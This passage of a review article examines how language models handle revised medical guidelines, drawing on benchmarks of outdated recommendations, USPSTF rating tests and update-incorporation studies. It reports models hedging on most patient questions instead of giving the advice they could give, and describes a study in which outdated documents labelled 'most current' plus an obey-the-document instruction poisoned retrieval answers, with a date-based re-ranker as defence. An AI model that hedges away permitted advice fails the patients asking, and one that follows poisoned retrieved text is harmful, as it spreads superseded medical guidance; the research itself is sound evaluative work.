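A better test includes both the old recommendation and wrong answers that nobody recommended. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called TempoMed-Bench. The researchers gathered about 23,000 candidate guideline papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical articles. A language model then picked out the guidelines issued by professional societies and linked each one to earlier versions from the same society on the same topic. Where the archive had the full text of both versions, the model extracted the recommendations that had changed, and a second model checked them.

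The resulting test had 721 multiple-choice questions with five options each: the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers that match neither version, and "I don't know". The researchers asked each question with the options in three different orders, since models sometimes choose an option because of its position in the list. They tested 14 models, and the table gives the percentages for six of them.

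| Model | Current | Outdated | Either distractor | "I don't know" | Outdated, as a share of current plus outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71 | 15 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71 | 17 | 3 | 0 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 8 | 2 | 37 | 14 |
| MedGemma 27B | 54 | 16 | 6 | 24 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55 | 25 | 14 | 6 | 32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54 | 27 | 16 | 4 | 34 |

(About 9 percent of the answers from the three GPT models were invalid.)

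GPT-5 chose the outdated option about ten times as often as it chose each distractor, while Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, chose it about three and a half times as often. Part of the gap may come from weak distractors, which a capable model can rule out without knowing either guideline. But a model that could only rule out the distractors would split its answers evenly between the old and new recommendations, and GPT-5 chose the new one more than 80% of the time.

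GPT-4o has the lowest stale share of the 14 models, at 8 percent, mainly because it declined to answer more than a third of the questions. When it did choose one of the two versions, it chose the outdated one 14 percent of the time, not far below GPT-5's 18 percent. If a test reported only the stale share, a model could get a better result by declining to answer.

When the stronger models pick a version of the guideline at all, they pick an outdated one between one time in seven and one time in five. A patient might see a different rate, because the test questions list the correct answer among the options and name the guideline and the year of its current version, which a 72-year-old asking about aspirin would not do. The questions also cover every kind of guideline change, and Guan and colleagues give no separate figure for changes to or from insufficient evidence.

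Accuracy fell steadily as guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at each model's training cutoff. Like Vladika and colleagues, Guan and colleagues suspect that newer findings appear less often in training text, but neither group tested this.

### Asking about a past year

Sometimes the old rating is the right answer. A lawyer or doctor reviewing a decision from 2018 needs to know that aspirin for people over 70 was rated I (insufficient evidence) at the time. Guan and colleagues tested models on such cases by changing the year in each question to that of the older guideline, which made the outdated option correct. Accuracy fell to between 25 and 54 percent of its original level.

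The researchers suspect that models forget historical knowledge during training. The published figures also allow a simpler explanation, that the year in the question has little effect on the models' answers. Excluding invalid answers and "I don't know", GPT-4.1 chose the older recommendation about 19 percent of the time when the question named the current year and 27 percent when it named the earlier one. For GPT-5, the shares were 17 and 38 percent. Changing the year should have changed nearly every answer, but it changed at most about a fifth of them.

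In another test, the researchers used guidelines with exactly two versions. For each year from 2000 to 2026, they asked models whether they agreed with the old statement and with the new one. The correct pattern was to agree with the old statement up to the year of the update and with the new one from then on. GPT-5 produced this pattern in 3.6 percent of cases, apparently 2 out of 55. In 78 percent, its answers followed no coherent pattern. Three smaller models never placed a change in the right year. In more than half of the cases, one of them, MedGemma 4B, agreed with both statements for every year.

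This standard is very strict. Each case requires 54 answers, and if one wrong answer is enough to fail a case, a model that got 98 percent of them right would pass only about a third of the time. Even so, 2 in 55 is far below a third. A model that can't identify when a recommendation changed also can't be relied on to date the one it gives.

Guan and colleagues then let the two strongest models use search agents, programs that choose what to look up. The effect on questions about current guidelines was small and inconsistent. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 79.7 to 85.3 percent with the agent ToolUniverse and fell to 76.6 percent with another, Biomni. GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by about one point either way. In one failed case described in the paper, the agent found the correct guideline, but a web search also returned conflicting documents, and the model answered wrongly.

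### All the task force's recommendations

Only one large study covers the task force's own ratings. Johnson and Gaissmaier tested 28 models in 2025 and 10 in 2026 on all 142 recommendations from the May 2025 list. Three models were in both rounds. GPT-4o wrote a patient's question for each recommendation, such as whether a 70-year-old man who has smoked should have a scan for an enlarged abdominal artery. In the standard version, the patient added that they would treat the advice as hypothetical and nonbinding. GPT-4.1 mini then judged twice whether each reply matched the task force's recommendation, and the researchers counted the cases where its two judgments agreed.

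Overall, the replies matched the recommendation in 55 percent of cases in 2025 and 68 percent in 2026. The three models tested in both years scored about the same each time, so the gain came from newer models. Agreement varied widely by grade.

| Task force grade | Match, 2025 | Match, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84.8% | 93.3% |
| B | 72.9% | 83.9% |
| C | 91.8% | 94.9% |
| D | 61.7% | 82.7% |
| I | 28.3% | 40.7% |

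Outdated training text does not explain the 59 percent failure rate in the bottom row, which covers I statements. Most of the I statements on the list have been an I for as long as the current wording has existed or since the topic was new, so a model that had learned only old text would get them right. Old text would cause errors in this row only where a definite grade had become an I, as with scoliosis and with anemia screening in pregnancy, and there are too few such cases to account for the failure rate. An outdated I statement would instead cause an error in the B or D row, as with aspirin, so the bottom row does not prove that models hold outdated I statements.

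Most of the I row must therefore reflect something else, such as a model recommending a service on which the task force takes no position. In a separate analysis, GPT-4.1 mini sorted the replies by whether they recommended the service, advised against it, hedged, or said that evidence was lacking. It classed 98 percent of the 2025 replies and 85 percent of the 2026 replies as hedging, which included telling the patient to seek more information. Johnson and Gaissmaier regard this caution as the main reason for mismatches. It would explain why the models did best on C ratings, since a C rating means doctors should weigh the patient's circumstances and preferences, and a hedged reply gives much the same advice.

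However, their own experiments with wording are evidence against hedging as the main cause. When they removed the remark about hypothetical advice, the hedging rate fell from 85 to 51 percent, but the average match across the ten models rose only from about 68 to 70 percent. When they added worked examples to the question, hedging rose to 98 percent and the average match was about 69 percent. If hedging caused most of the mismatches, the match should have fallen substantially as hedging increased.

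Asking for a letter grade made more difference. The models of 2026 matched 80 percent of the official grades when they were given the task force's scale and told to grade each service. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5 did best, each matching 134 of 142 grades, or 94.4 percent. Each missed only 8 grades, so each matched at least 86 percent of the 58 I statements. Across all the models, the I grade was still the hardest to match.

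GPT-5.5 is a useful case because it also took the advice test, where its replies failed to match in 26 of 139 cases. It got only 8 grades wrong. So in many of the cases where its advice departed from the task force, the model could have given the right grade. When the researchers had it reason step by step before advising the patient, its match rose from 81 to 96 percent. The weights were the same in both conditions, so an old rating stored in them can't account for the difference. (Other language models rewrote the questions for this condition and may have slipped in some helpful hints.)

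None of this rules out outdated answers, because the study compares every reply with a single list from one date and never checks whether a wrong reply matches the previous grade. If a chatbot tells the 72-year-old that evidence on aspirin is insufficient, the study records a mismatch with the D grade, just as it would if the chatbot had recommended aspirin. Agreement with D grades rose by 21 points between the two rounds, but the results don't show whether the newer models had learned newer ratings or had become more willing to advise against interventions.

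The judging also adds some uncertainty. Two runs of one model usually agree, which shows that its judgments are consistent but not that they are correct. I statements are probably the hardest to judge. "This is a decision to make with your doctor" could be read as agreeing with an I statement or as failing to report one, and Johnson and Gaissmaier had no human raters to check which reading GPT-4.1 mini tended to choose.

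### Weak evidence in heart guidelines

Wang and Chen also found that models handle weak evidence poorly. The American Heart Association (AHA) gives each recommendation a level of evidence, from A for several good trials down to C for limited data or expert opinion, and a separate class for the strength of the advice. The researchers asked models whether evidence supported each of 2,581 AHA recommendations issued between 2020 and 2025. GPT-4o mini answered 94 percent correctly and made 158 errors.

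Of those errors, 101 concerned recommendations that rest on limited data or expert opinion, and only 3 concerned recommendations at level A. Class 2b, the weakest kind of positive advice, accounted for 115 of the 158. The paper doesn't compare these counts with the number of recommendations at each level, so part of the clustering may reflect how many heart recommendations rest on limited data.

In the 158 cases the model got wrong, it answered "unknown" 132 times and "no" 26 times, while the answer key had "yes". "Unknown" is a defensible answer when the question is whether evidence supports advice that rests on expert opinion alone. The model's answers in these cases were less confident than the guideline's advice, but on Cochrane questions with no good evidence they were often more confident than the reviewers' conclusions. Both results suggest that models handle weak evidence badly in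 general, which would produce errors on I statements even in a model trained only on current text.

### Answer keys and newer models

An answer key from a single date can also rank models in the wrong order. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on current cancer guidelines and then tested it on MedGUIDE, the benchmark of cancer decision trees. On liver cancer, where the guideline hadn't changed, the model's score rose from 63 to 82 percent. On the most common type of lung cancer, where the guideline had changed a lot, its score fell from 33 to 23 percent. The researchers attribute the drop to the old answer key. On their own lung cancer questions, which had current answers, the same model improved from 45 to 58 percent.

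Their explanation is probably right for that model, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82 and 85 percent on the same outdated lung cancer questions. Either those newer models still give many superseded recommendations, or the answer key is less outdated than the researchers believe. Only scoring the models against both the old and updated keys could show which is true.

Bergamaschi and colleagues tested the most recent models, on cases drawn from recent changes in BMJ Best Practice. Without search, seven Gemini models followed the new guidance in 70.9 percent of cases on average. The researchers write that the models often fell back on superseded recommendations, but they report only how closely each plan followed the new guidance, so the share of plans that followed outdated guidance could be anything up to 29 percent. Zeng and colleagues also included a closed-book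 condition in their benchmark of 1,709 revised recommendations, though their main results come from models that were given the new text.

The 70.9 percent needs explaining, because many of those changes probably came too late for the models to learn. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) found that models followed recommendations even from guidelines that came out after the models did. In 20 cases that the researchers examined by hand, some of the new guidelines had kept a recommendation from an earlier version, and others required only ordinary medical knowledge or kindness toward the patient. Bergamaschi and colleagues selected real changes, so kept recommendations can't explain their result, but general medical knowledge still could. A model might advise a 72-year-old against aspirin because it learned about bleeding in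 the ASPREE trial, without having learned about the task force's D rating.

### A test that would isolate stale ratings

Nobody appears to have published a test that distinguishes models repeating outdated I statements from models that are hedging, overconfident or ignorant. The task force's rating histories contain the data for such a test. It would pair the old and new ratings of services that moved into or out of I, and use reaffirmed I statements as controls. The table shows how four kinds of model would answer.

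| Model | I became a definite grade (aspirin at 70 or older) | Definite grade became I (anemia screening in pregnancy) | I reaffirmed (vitamin D deficiency screening) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has current ratings | D | I | I |
| Has old ratings | I | B | I |
| Says "insufficient" to everything | I | I | I |
| Never says "insufficient" | Some definite grade | Some definite grade | Some definite grade |

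Judged on the aspirin column alone, the model that always answers "insufficient" looks stale, and the model that never does may look current. Both impressions can be checked against the other two columns, where the first model gets the pregnancy question right, which a stale model would not, and the second gets the vitamin D question wrong.

Services that have always had a definite grade would make a useful fourth group, because they would show how often a model says "insufficient" out of habit. In an invented example, a model says it for 40 percent of the services that used to have an I rating and for 10 percent of those that never did. The old ratings would then account for about 30 percentage points, provided that the two groups are otherwise alike. If the model said "insufficient" for 40 percent of both groups, the test would give no evidence of staleness.

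The test questions would need to be worded in several ways. Asking for the task force's latest grade and its date tests whether the model has learned the rating. Asking a patient's question without mentioning the task force tests whether the rating affects the model's advice. GPT-5.5's results show how much performance on the two can differ. It would also help to have people write the questions. Wang and Chen had reviewers write 75, and the models scored roughly ten points lower on them than on questions written by a language model. The human-written questions more often asked whether any good evidence existed, which is what an I statement is about.

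Tests should score answers about ratings that changed after a model's training cutoff separately from answers about ratings that changed before it. Human raters should check at least a sample of the replies, especially those that mention uncertainty but don't make clear whether the task force has reached a conclusion.

The main obstacle is the small number of cases. Only about 15 I statements have become definite grades, based on NIH's count plus the later changes to aspirin, drug use screening and 3D mammography. If a model gave the outdated rating for 40 percent of them, the margin of error would be roughly 25 points either way. Asking each question in many different wordings would make the result for each rating more reliable but wouldn't add ratings. The 237 Cochrane questions that went from "not enough information" to a definite verdict could provide a large enough sample if researchers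 relabeled them to count low certainty as insufficient evidence.

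## What happens when a model is given the current text

When a retrieved page contradicts what a model learned in training, the model may follow the page, ignore it, or blend the two.

Suppose a 30-year-old asks a chatbot whether her doctor should be asking her about drug use. The USPSTF's *Unhealthy Drug Use* (2020) changed the 2008 rating for adults from I (insufficient evidence) to B (recommended), provided the clinic can offer or arrange care, and kept the I for adolescents. The chatbot retrieves the 2020 recommendation, but its model learned mostly from copies of the 2008 text.

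| What the model does | Its answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the page | The task force recommends asking adults about drug use where a clinic can offer care or refer them for it (B, 2020). | Correct |
| Ignores the page | The task force has found too little evidence to judge this screening. | Stale answer, possibly with the 2020 page cited beside it |
| Blends the two | The task force recommends asking adults about drug use, but the evidence is insufficient to say whether benefits exceed harms. | Right grade, with a reason that no longer applies |

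The blended answer is the hardest to catch because its grade is correct. It also contradicts itself, since a B grade requires at least moderate certainty.

A model could also produce the blend by misreading the current text. The 2020 page includes an I statement for adolescents, in the task force's standard wording, which the model could wrongly apply to adults. In its press release, *U.S. Preventive Services Task Force Issues Final Recommendation Statement* (2020), the USPSTF announced that "for the first time" it had enough evidence to recommend the questions for adults. That phrase makes the mistake less likely because it shows that the rating changed and in which direction.

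### Training against supplied text

Researchers call a conflict between the supplied text and what a model learned in training a context-memory conflict. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) distinguishes it from inter-context conflict, where the supplied passages contradict each other, and intra-memory conflict, where the model learned contradictory information in training. A changed rating can cause all three at once if the old and new versions both appear in the training data and in the search results.

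Estimates of how often models follow supplied text vary widely. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped one name for another in an existing passage and found that models kept their trained answer 47 percent of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the new answer and found that models followed them 96 percent of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. Quantity also matters. In a third study, models that received 50 to 100 passages fell back on memorized answers less than 3.6 percent of the time.

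A task force statement is coherent and detailed, which should favor the new rating. But *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text is least persuasive on facts that change over time or are disputed. These traits predicted a model's resistance to the text better than the fact's popularity did. A rating that has gone from I to B has changed over time, so a model may resist the updated statement.

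In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) tested the conflict with 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. They built 920 test cases from these questions, each with one document supporting the correct answer and one supporting the wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the eight models they tested.

| Model | No document | Correct document | Wrong document | Correct, then wrong | Wrong, then correct |
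|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| Meditron3 8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

GPT-4o scored close to perfect when given a correct document, while GPT-4.1 mini lost almost half its correct answers when given a wrong one. Llama 3.1 8B did worse even with the correct document. The documents averaged 2,347 words, so a small model may have missed the relevant passage. Meditron3 8B, the same Llama model with further medical training, made much better use of them.

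The order of the documents also mattered. GPT-4o lost 13 points when the wrong document came first, but a much smaller model did better with the correct document last. If a search returns both the 2008 and 2020 statements, the model's answer may depend on which one the software lists first.

The wrong documents in that test had never been correct, so it measures the effect of conflicting documents but not of outdated ones. *HoH* (2025) tests outdated passages directly, on general knowledge. Adding them lowered accuracy even when the current passage was also present, and outdated passages alone did more harm than having no relevant passage. Medical searches are likely to return a mix of current and outdated documents. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) describes about 400,000 documents retrieved for questions about medicines, published between 1975 and 2025.

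Models also do little to check the text they are given. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatment in reports of real randomized trials with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an object such as a bowling ball, or a poison. The nine models mostly accepted the reports and answered confidently. When the researchers told them to be skeptical, they answered "uncertain" somewhat more often but still accepted many absurd treatments.

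That result suggests a risk for I statements still in force. In the same experiment, supplying trial reports made "uncertain" a much less common answer, whatever the treatment was. Mo and colleagues didn't test questions on which the original reviewers found the evidence insufficient, which are the ones that matter here. But a system that retrieves individual trials on vitamin D deficiency screening, without the task force's judgment of them, could plausibly push a model toward a definite answer that the panel has declined to give.

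### The top abstract from PubMed

Vladika and colleagues tried the simplest form of retrieval on their 512 questions with changed Cochrane verdicts. For each question, they searched PubMed, the main database of medical papers, and added the top result's abstract to the model's input.

All five models tested got better at predicting the current verdicts. Qwen 2.5 improved the most; its F1 score rose 16.2 points to 42.2. DeepSeek-V3 improved the least, rising 3.2 points to 35.4. GPT-4o, Mistral's model and Llama 3.3 scored between 38 and 40. These are poor results for models that had a research abstract to read, since random guessing among the three labels would score about 33.

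The test can't distinguish poor searching from poor reading. PubMed lists every edition of a Cochrane review, along with individual trials and papers on neighboring questions, and Vladika and colleagues don't report how often the top abstract was the current review. If it usually wasn't, the models may have read the abstract correctly and still had no way to find the answer. The same limitation applies to the search agents that Guan and colleagues tested, which had similarly small and inconsistent effects.

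### Recognizing a revision without fully applying it

ChronoEvo, a benchmark that Zeng and colleagues released in October 2026, gives the model the relevant passage, so the model doesn't have to find it. The researchers started with the guideline histories in TempoMed-Bench and kept pairs in which the later guideline clearly revised the earlier one. GPT-5 extracted 1,849 candidate changes and rechecked each against both guidelines, which left 1,709. These changes come from 275 guideline families and fall into 12 types. They include 541 additions, 149 changes in strength or certainty, and 73 replacements.

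There were three evidence conditions:

- Closed-book: the model received only the clinical topic.
- Prior-only: it also received the old recommendation and its year.
- Full evidence: it received the topic, the old recommendation, and passages from the updated guideline, with both years, and had to update the recommendation.

Zeng and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model, most closely. They first compared wording, using an F1 score for shared words:

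gain = F1(answer, new recommendation) − F1(old recommendation, new recommendation)

A positive gain means the model's answer was closer to the new recommendation than the old recommendation was. With full evidence, the gain was positive for 90.2 percent of revisions and averaged 0.276.

An answer can share words with the current recommendation but differ in meaning, so GPT-5 also graded each full-evidence answer on three criteria. Recognition means the answer reflects the direction of the change. Clinical correctness means it agrees with the current recommendation. Full incorporation means it includes every clinically important part of the revision, such as the population, the conditions and the strength of the advice.

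An answer about the drug use rating can reflect the change and still be wrong or incomplete. "The task force now recommends asking patients about drug use" reflects the change but is wrong for a 15-year-old. "The task force recommends asking adults about drug use" is correct, but to count as full incorporation it would also have to include the condition that care must be available.

The table gives the percentages for six of the 14 models. The gap is recognition minus full incorporation, in percentage points.

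| Model | Recognized | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4 | 74.0 | 50.7 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0 | 83.0 | 63.2 | 30.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1 | 82.6 | 60.4 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2 | 89.2 | 75.9 | 21.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 | 20.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost always detected that the guidance had changed, but more than a fifth of its answers left out or distorted something important. Larger models in the same family scored higher overall but did not significantly narrow this gap.

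Zeng and colleagues publish these three scores only for the full-evidence condition, so readers can't tell how much the new passages improved the answers compared with closed-book ones. The old recommendation was also in the prompt, so a model that repeated it may have copied it from there rather than recalled it from training.

### When only the certainty changes

Qwen3-4B kept clinically meaningful outdated content in 5.9 percent of its answers overall. The rate was 10.7 percent for changes in strength or certainty and 3.0 percent for additions. After adjusting for the length of the texts, the years between guidelines and the similarity of the old and new wording, the odds of keeping old content were 4.40 times as high for changes in strength or certainty, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.84 to 10.54. (Odds are the chance of an event divided by the chance that it doesn't happen,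 so 10.7 percent is odds of about 0.12.)

The interval is wide because each of the two percentages represents only about 16 answers. The comparison is also with additions, which are easy because the model usually has no earlier recommendation to keep. Across the other ten types, the published figures imply a rate of about 7 percent. Changes in certainty still look harder than average, but by much less than the ratio of 4.40 suggests.

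Of the 12 types, this one is closest to an I statement that has changed to a B recommendation. The service stays the same, but the panel changes its view of how certain the evidence is and how strongly to recommend the service. An old sentence about insufficient evidence still seems relevant because it concerns the same service, whereas an outdated dose would obviously conflict with the new one.

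The match isn't exact, because moving from no recommendation to a B could also count as an addition, and Zeng and colleagues give no separate figure for insufficient-evidence ratings. The drug use update also changed the population by separating adults from adolescents. Revisions that widened or narrowed the eligible population had almost the same rate of outdated content, at 10.6 and 9.2 percent.

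### How serious the omissions are

An incomplete answer can still be safe to act on. Two physicians read 300 of the answers and found that 144 had not fully incorporated the revision. Of those, 61 were clinically wrong and 83 were acceptable. Zeng and colleagues included extra cases of some difficult types, so these proportions don't apply to the whole benchmark. An answer that omits the condition about available care would still lead the 30-year-old to much the same conversation with her doctor, but one that omits the word "adults" would mislead the parents of a teenager.

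Outdated content explains only a small part of the failures. Qwen3-4B failed to fully incorporate 41.5 percent of the revisions, about seven times the share in which it kept old guidance. In many of the other failures, it left out part of the new text. The instructions may have encouraged these omissions by asking for a direct and concise recommendation, while the scoring required every important detail. Consistent with this, longer recommendations were harder to incorporate fully.

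The effect of a prompt change supports this reading. Telling Qwen3-4B to give the updated evidence priority over older guidance reduced outdated content from 5.9 to 4.3 percent and answers that mixed incompatible old and new advice from 4.5 to 2.7 percent. Clinical correctness rose from 80.2 to 82.6 percent. Full incorporation of the updated evidence rose only from 58.5 to 59.3 percent, a difference that chance could explain. The instruction is easy to add and seems worth including, but it mainly reduces outdated and mixed advice, which is a smaller problem than incomplete incorporation.

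The scores depend heavily on GPT-5, which extracted the revisions, verified them and judged the answers. An error in how it interpreted a guideline could therefore carry through all three stages. GPT-5.6 Sol rescored the Qwen3-4B answers and found nearly the same gap, 31.4 points against 32.3, but it comes from the same developer and could make some of the same errors.

The physicians' ratings are a better check. They agreed with GPT-5 on recognition in 99 percent of the 300 cases and on full incorporation in 85 percent. GPT-5 rated 57.3 percent of the answers as full incorporation, compared with 52.0 percent for the physicians. However, the physicians were an orthopedic surgeon and a cardiac surgeon, and the guidelines covered many other specialties. The gap is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

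### When the retrieved document is out of date

ChronoEvo assumes that the software found the right guideline. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested what happens when it finds the superseded one. They collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. They counted an answer as poisoned only if the model answered correctly without a document and no longer did so after reading an outdated one.

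The outdated document contained little more than a year and the old advice. Ahmed and colleagues varied its label and the instructions that came with it. The table gives the share of previously correct medical answers that each model no longer got right.

| What accompanied the outdated advice | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Its year only | 37% | 30% |
| Its year and the label "most current" | 61% | 34% |
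| Its year and an instruction to follow it | 75% | 66% |
| Its year, the label and the instruction | 76% | 66% |

The instruction was to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. A developer might well write this to stop a model from relying on old training, but here it roughly doubled the damage.

Larger models did no better than smaller ones. When given both the label and the instruction, Llama 3.1 70B lost 58 of its 64 correct medical answers and Qwen2.5 72B lost 47 of 55. GPT-5.5 lost 74 of 83 in a separate test, apparently under the same conditions. Outside medicine, the four Qwen and Llama models lost between 17 and 62 percent of their correct answers.

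These high figures come from a prompt that falsely described the old advice as the most current and told the model to obey it, so the model was doing roughly what the developer asked. The figures of 30 and 37 percent are a fairer measure of how easily an old document alone misleads a model, though they come from two small models.

With current documents and the same instruction, six models each gave the current answer to 86 or 87 of the 87 medical questions, and none got a question wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Ahmed and colleagues don't report the same test without the instruction, so their study doesn't show how often a model would follow a current document without being told to. But the result suggests that a short, direct passage and a firm instruction can overcome the resistance to changing facts reported in *Understanding the Interplay*.

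A model that can recognize a document as outdated may still answer incorrectly when given it. In a separate prompt, Llama 3.1 8B labeled all 87 outdated medical passages as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When it was then asked 53 of the questions, given the outdated passage for each and told to follow it, it answered 35 incorrectly.

### Publication dates and end dates

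Ahmed and colleagues also kept the old document and changed only the date of the question. For the 2016 aspirin statement, this would be like asking what the advice is in 2020, when the statement was in force, and again in 2024, when it no longer was. A model that handled dates correctly would give the old answer for 2020 and the new answer for 2024.

When the prompt gave only dates, Qwen2.5 72B switched correctly in 6 of 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 7. When it also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, they switched correctly in 50 and 47. The smaller models improved much less. A year on a document shows when the advice began, but a model can't tell from that alone when the advice ended. Dates seem to be more useful when a model has two versions to compare, as in Oh and colleagues' experiment, where swapping the collection dates changed many answers.

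The researchers also traced the effect inside the two large models. They took the internal values at the position of the question's date in a prompt where the advice was valid, and copied them into a prompt where it had lapsed. The answer shifted strongly back toward the old advice, while copying the values at the document's own date did almost nothing. The test used 20 cases per model, all of which had already shown the expected switch, so it shows that large models can use an end date but doesn't measure how often they do.

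The near-perfect switching also depended on the format. The model chose between an old answer and a new one, so ruling out the old answer left only the current one. A patient's question doesn't include those options. A version record could supply the date the 2016 aspirin rating ended, April 2022, which would help a chatbot avoid giving that rating. The chatbot would still need the new document to find out that the new rating is a D.

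### Filtering by date

The alternative is to keep outdated documents from reaching the model. Ahmed and colleagues built a collection with one current and two outdated documents for each case, and a re-ranker, which is software that reorders search results before the model receives them. It scored the four closest matches with a fixed formula:

score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text mentions replacing earlier advice

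Tests of the re-ranker's effect on answers covered medicine and law, using Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o. With accurate dates, the share of poisoned answers fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. For GPT-4o's medical answers, the share fell from 62.1 to 52.9 percent. When the documents had no dates, three of the four results improved by 1.0 to 4.0 points and one worsened by 1.1, all within the range of chance. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document, so it did worse than a plain search.

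Even with accurate dates, more than half of the answers were poisoned. One possible reason is that the formula scales recency between the oldest and newest documents in the index. If the index spanned 40 years, the six years between the two aspirin statements would add only 0.5 × 6/40, or 0.075 points, to the newer one's score. An old statement could outscore the new one if it matched the wording of the question slightly better.

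A stricter rule did much better in a simpler test. When the software decided by recency and the current document had the correct date, poisoned answers fell from 16 of 66 to none for GPT-4o and from 27 of 77 to none for a Claude model. Ahmed and colleagues warn that this was an idealized setting. A real collection also contains drafts, news reports and other organizations' guidelines, any of which may be newer than the final statement in force.

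### When retrieval helps and when it harms

The medical results from Ahmed and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what share of retrieved documents can be outdated before retrieval stops improving accuracy. If a model's accuracy is *a* without a document, *c* with a current document and *s* with an outdated one, retrieval raises accuracy as long as the share of outdated documents is below (*c* − *a*)/(*c* − *s*).

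| Model | No document (*a*) | Current document (*c*) | Outdated document (*s*) | Break-even share of outdated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59% | 99% | 14% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 100% | 7% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95% | 100% (assumed) | 10% | 5% |

The estimate assumes that a question the model got wrong on its own stays wrong with an outdated document. It also applies only to prompts that tell the model to follow the document it receives. Under these conditions, a model that already knows most of the current answers needs a collection with far fewer outdated documents, because retrieval can correct only a few of its answers but could make many others wrong. GPT-5.5 would answer more accurately with no document if more than about one in 20 were outdated.

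All of those questions concern advice that has reversed. When the task force has only reaffirmed a rating, an older document usually leads a model to the right rating but the wrong date. A collection full of old pages can therefore look reliable on most I statements and still fail on aspirin and drug use.

The case for retrieval is strongest when the rating changed after the model's training cutoff, since the model can't have learned the new rating. Telling the model to follow the retrieved document then makes sense if the software has confirmed that the document is the final statement in force for the patient's age group. Without that check, the same instruction can make a model replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Even with the right document, the model needs to include the population and conditions along with the grade, which GPT-5.6 Sol still failed to do fully in about one case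 in five.

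## How to store, select and state ratings by date

The text of a statement can't show whether the statement is still in force. The task force's 2016 aspirin statement stopped being in force on 26 April 2022, but the wording of its recommendations didn't change. Software therefore has to keep a short, separate version record for each rating, with its issuer, population, grade, dates, status and successor.

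### What a version record holds

The table shows how a record for the 2016 rating of aspirin for people aged 70 or older might look in late 2026. The date of the last check is invented.

| Field | Entry | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | US Preventive Services Task Force | Taking another body's update for the task force's |
| Topic | Starting aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke | Missing a new version with a different title |
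| Population | Age 70 or older, no known cardiovascular disease, no raised risk of bleeding | Applying the rating to someone it doesn't cover |
| Grade | I | Turning "insufficient" into advice |
| Grading scheme | Definitions in use since July 2012 | Misreading a letter that has changed its meaning |
| Issue date | 11 April 2016 | Presenting the evidence of 2016 as today's |
| Last review | 11 April 2016 | Giving too old a date for a reaffirmed rating |
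| Status | Final | Reporting a draft as a decision |
| Successor | Statement of 26 April 2022 | Giving a stale answer |
| Date last checked | 20 November 2026 | Trusting a record that nobody has looked at for years |

The status can be draft, final, under update or inactive. "Superseded" isn't an option because the successor field already shows it, and recording the same fact in two fields could make them inconsistent.

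The task force reissues a reaffirmed rating with a new date, so the date of its last review is usually the same as the date of the statement. The last-review field matters more for bodies that review a guideline but keep its original date.

One statement usually needs several records. The 2016 aspirin statement needs four, one for each age group, and the 2022 statement needs two. The successor field should point to the whole new statement, because the old age groups may have no exact match in it. An age range doesn't always fully describe the population. According to the USPSTF, the 2016 recommendation for people in their fifties also required a life expectancy of at least ten years and a willingness to take aspirin daily for that long.

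### Where the entries come from

AHRQ, the agency that supports the task force, runs a data service that other organizations' software can query. Access requires approval, according to the USPSTF's *Prevention TaskForce API*. AHRQ's *Prevention TaskForce API Instructions for Use* (2020) lists the fields. The service returns JSON, a general-purpose text format, in its own layout.

Hospitals often exchange data using FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard from HL7 International. FHIR divides health data into "resources" with fixed fields. One resource, PlanDefinition, can hold a guideline recommendation. The table compares what each source offers.

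| Field | Task force website | AHRQ data service | FHIR PlanDefinition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Yes | Implied | `publisher` |
| Topic | Page title | `title`, `topic`, `uspstfAlias` | `title`, `topic` |
| Population | Summary table and text | `ageRange`, `sex`, `bmi`, `riskName` | `useContext` |
| Grade | Yes | `grade` | Needs an extension |
| Grading scheme | Separate page of definitions | `gradeVer` | Code system and version of the grade |
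| Issue date | Yes | `topicYear`, `pubDate` | `date` |
| Last review | No separate entry | No | `lastReviewDate` |
| Status | Banner on old pages, list of work in progress | No | `status` |
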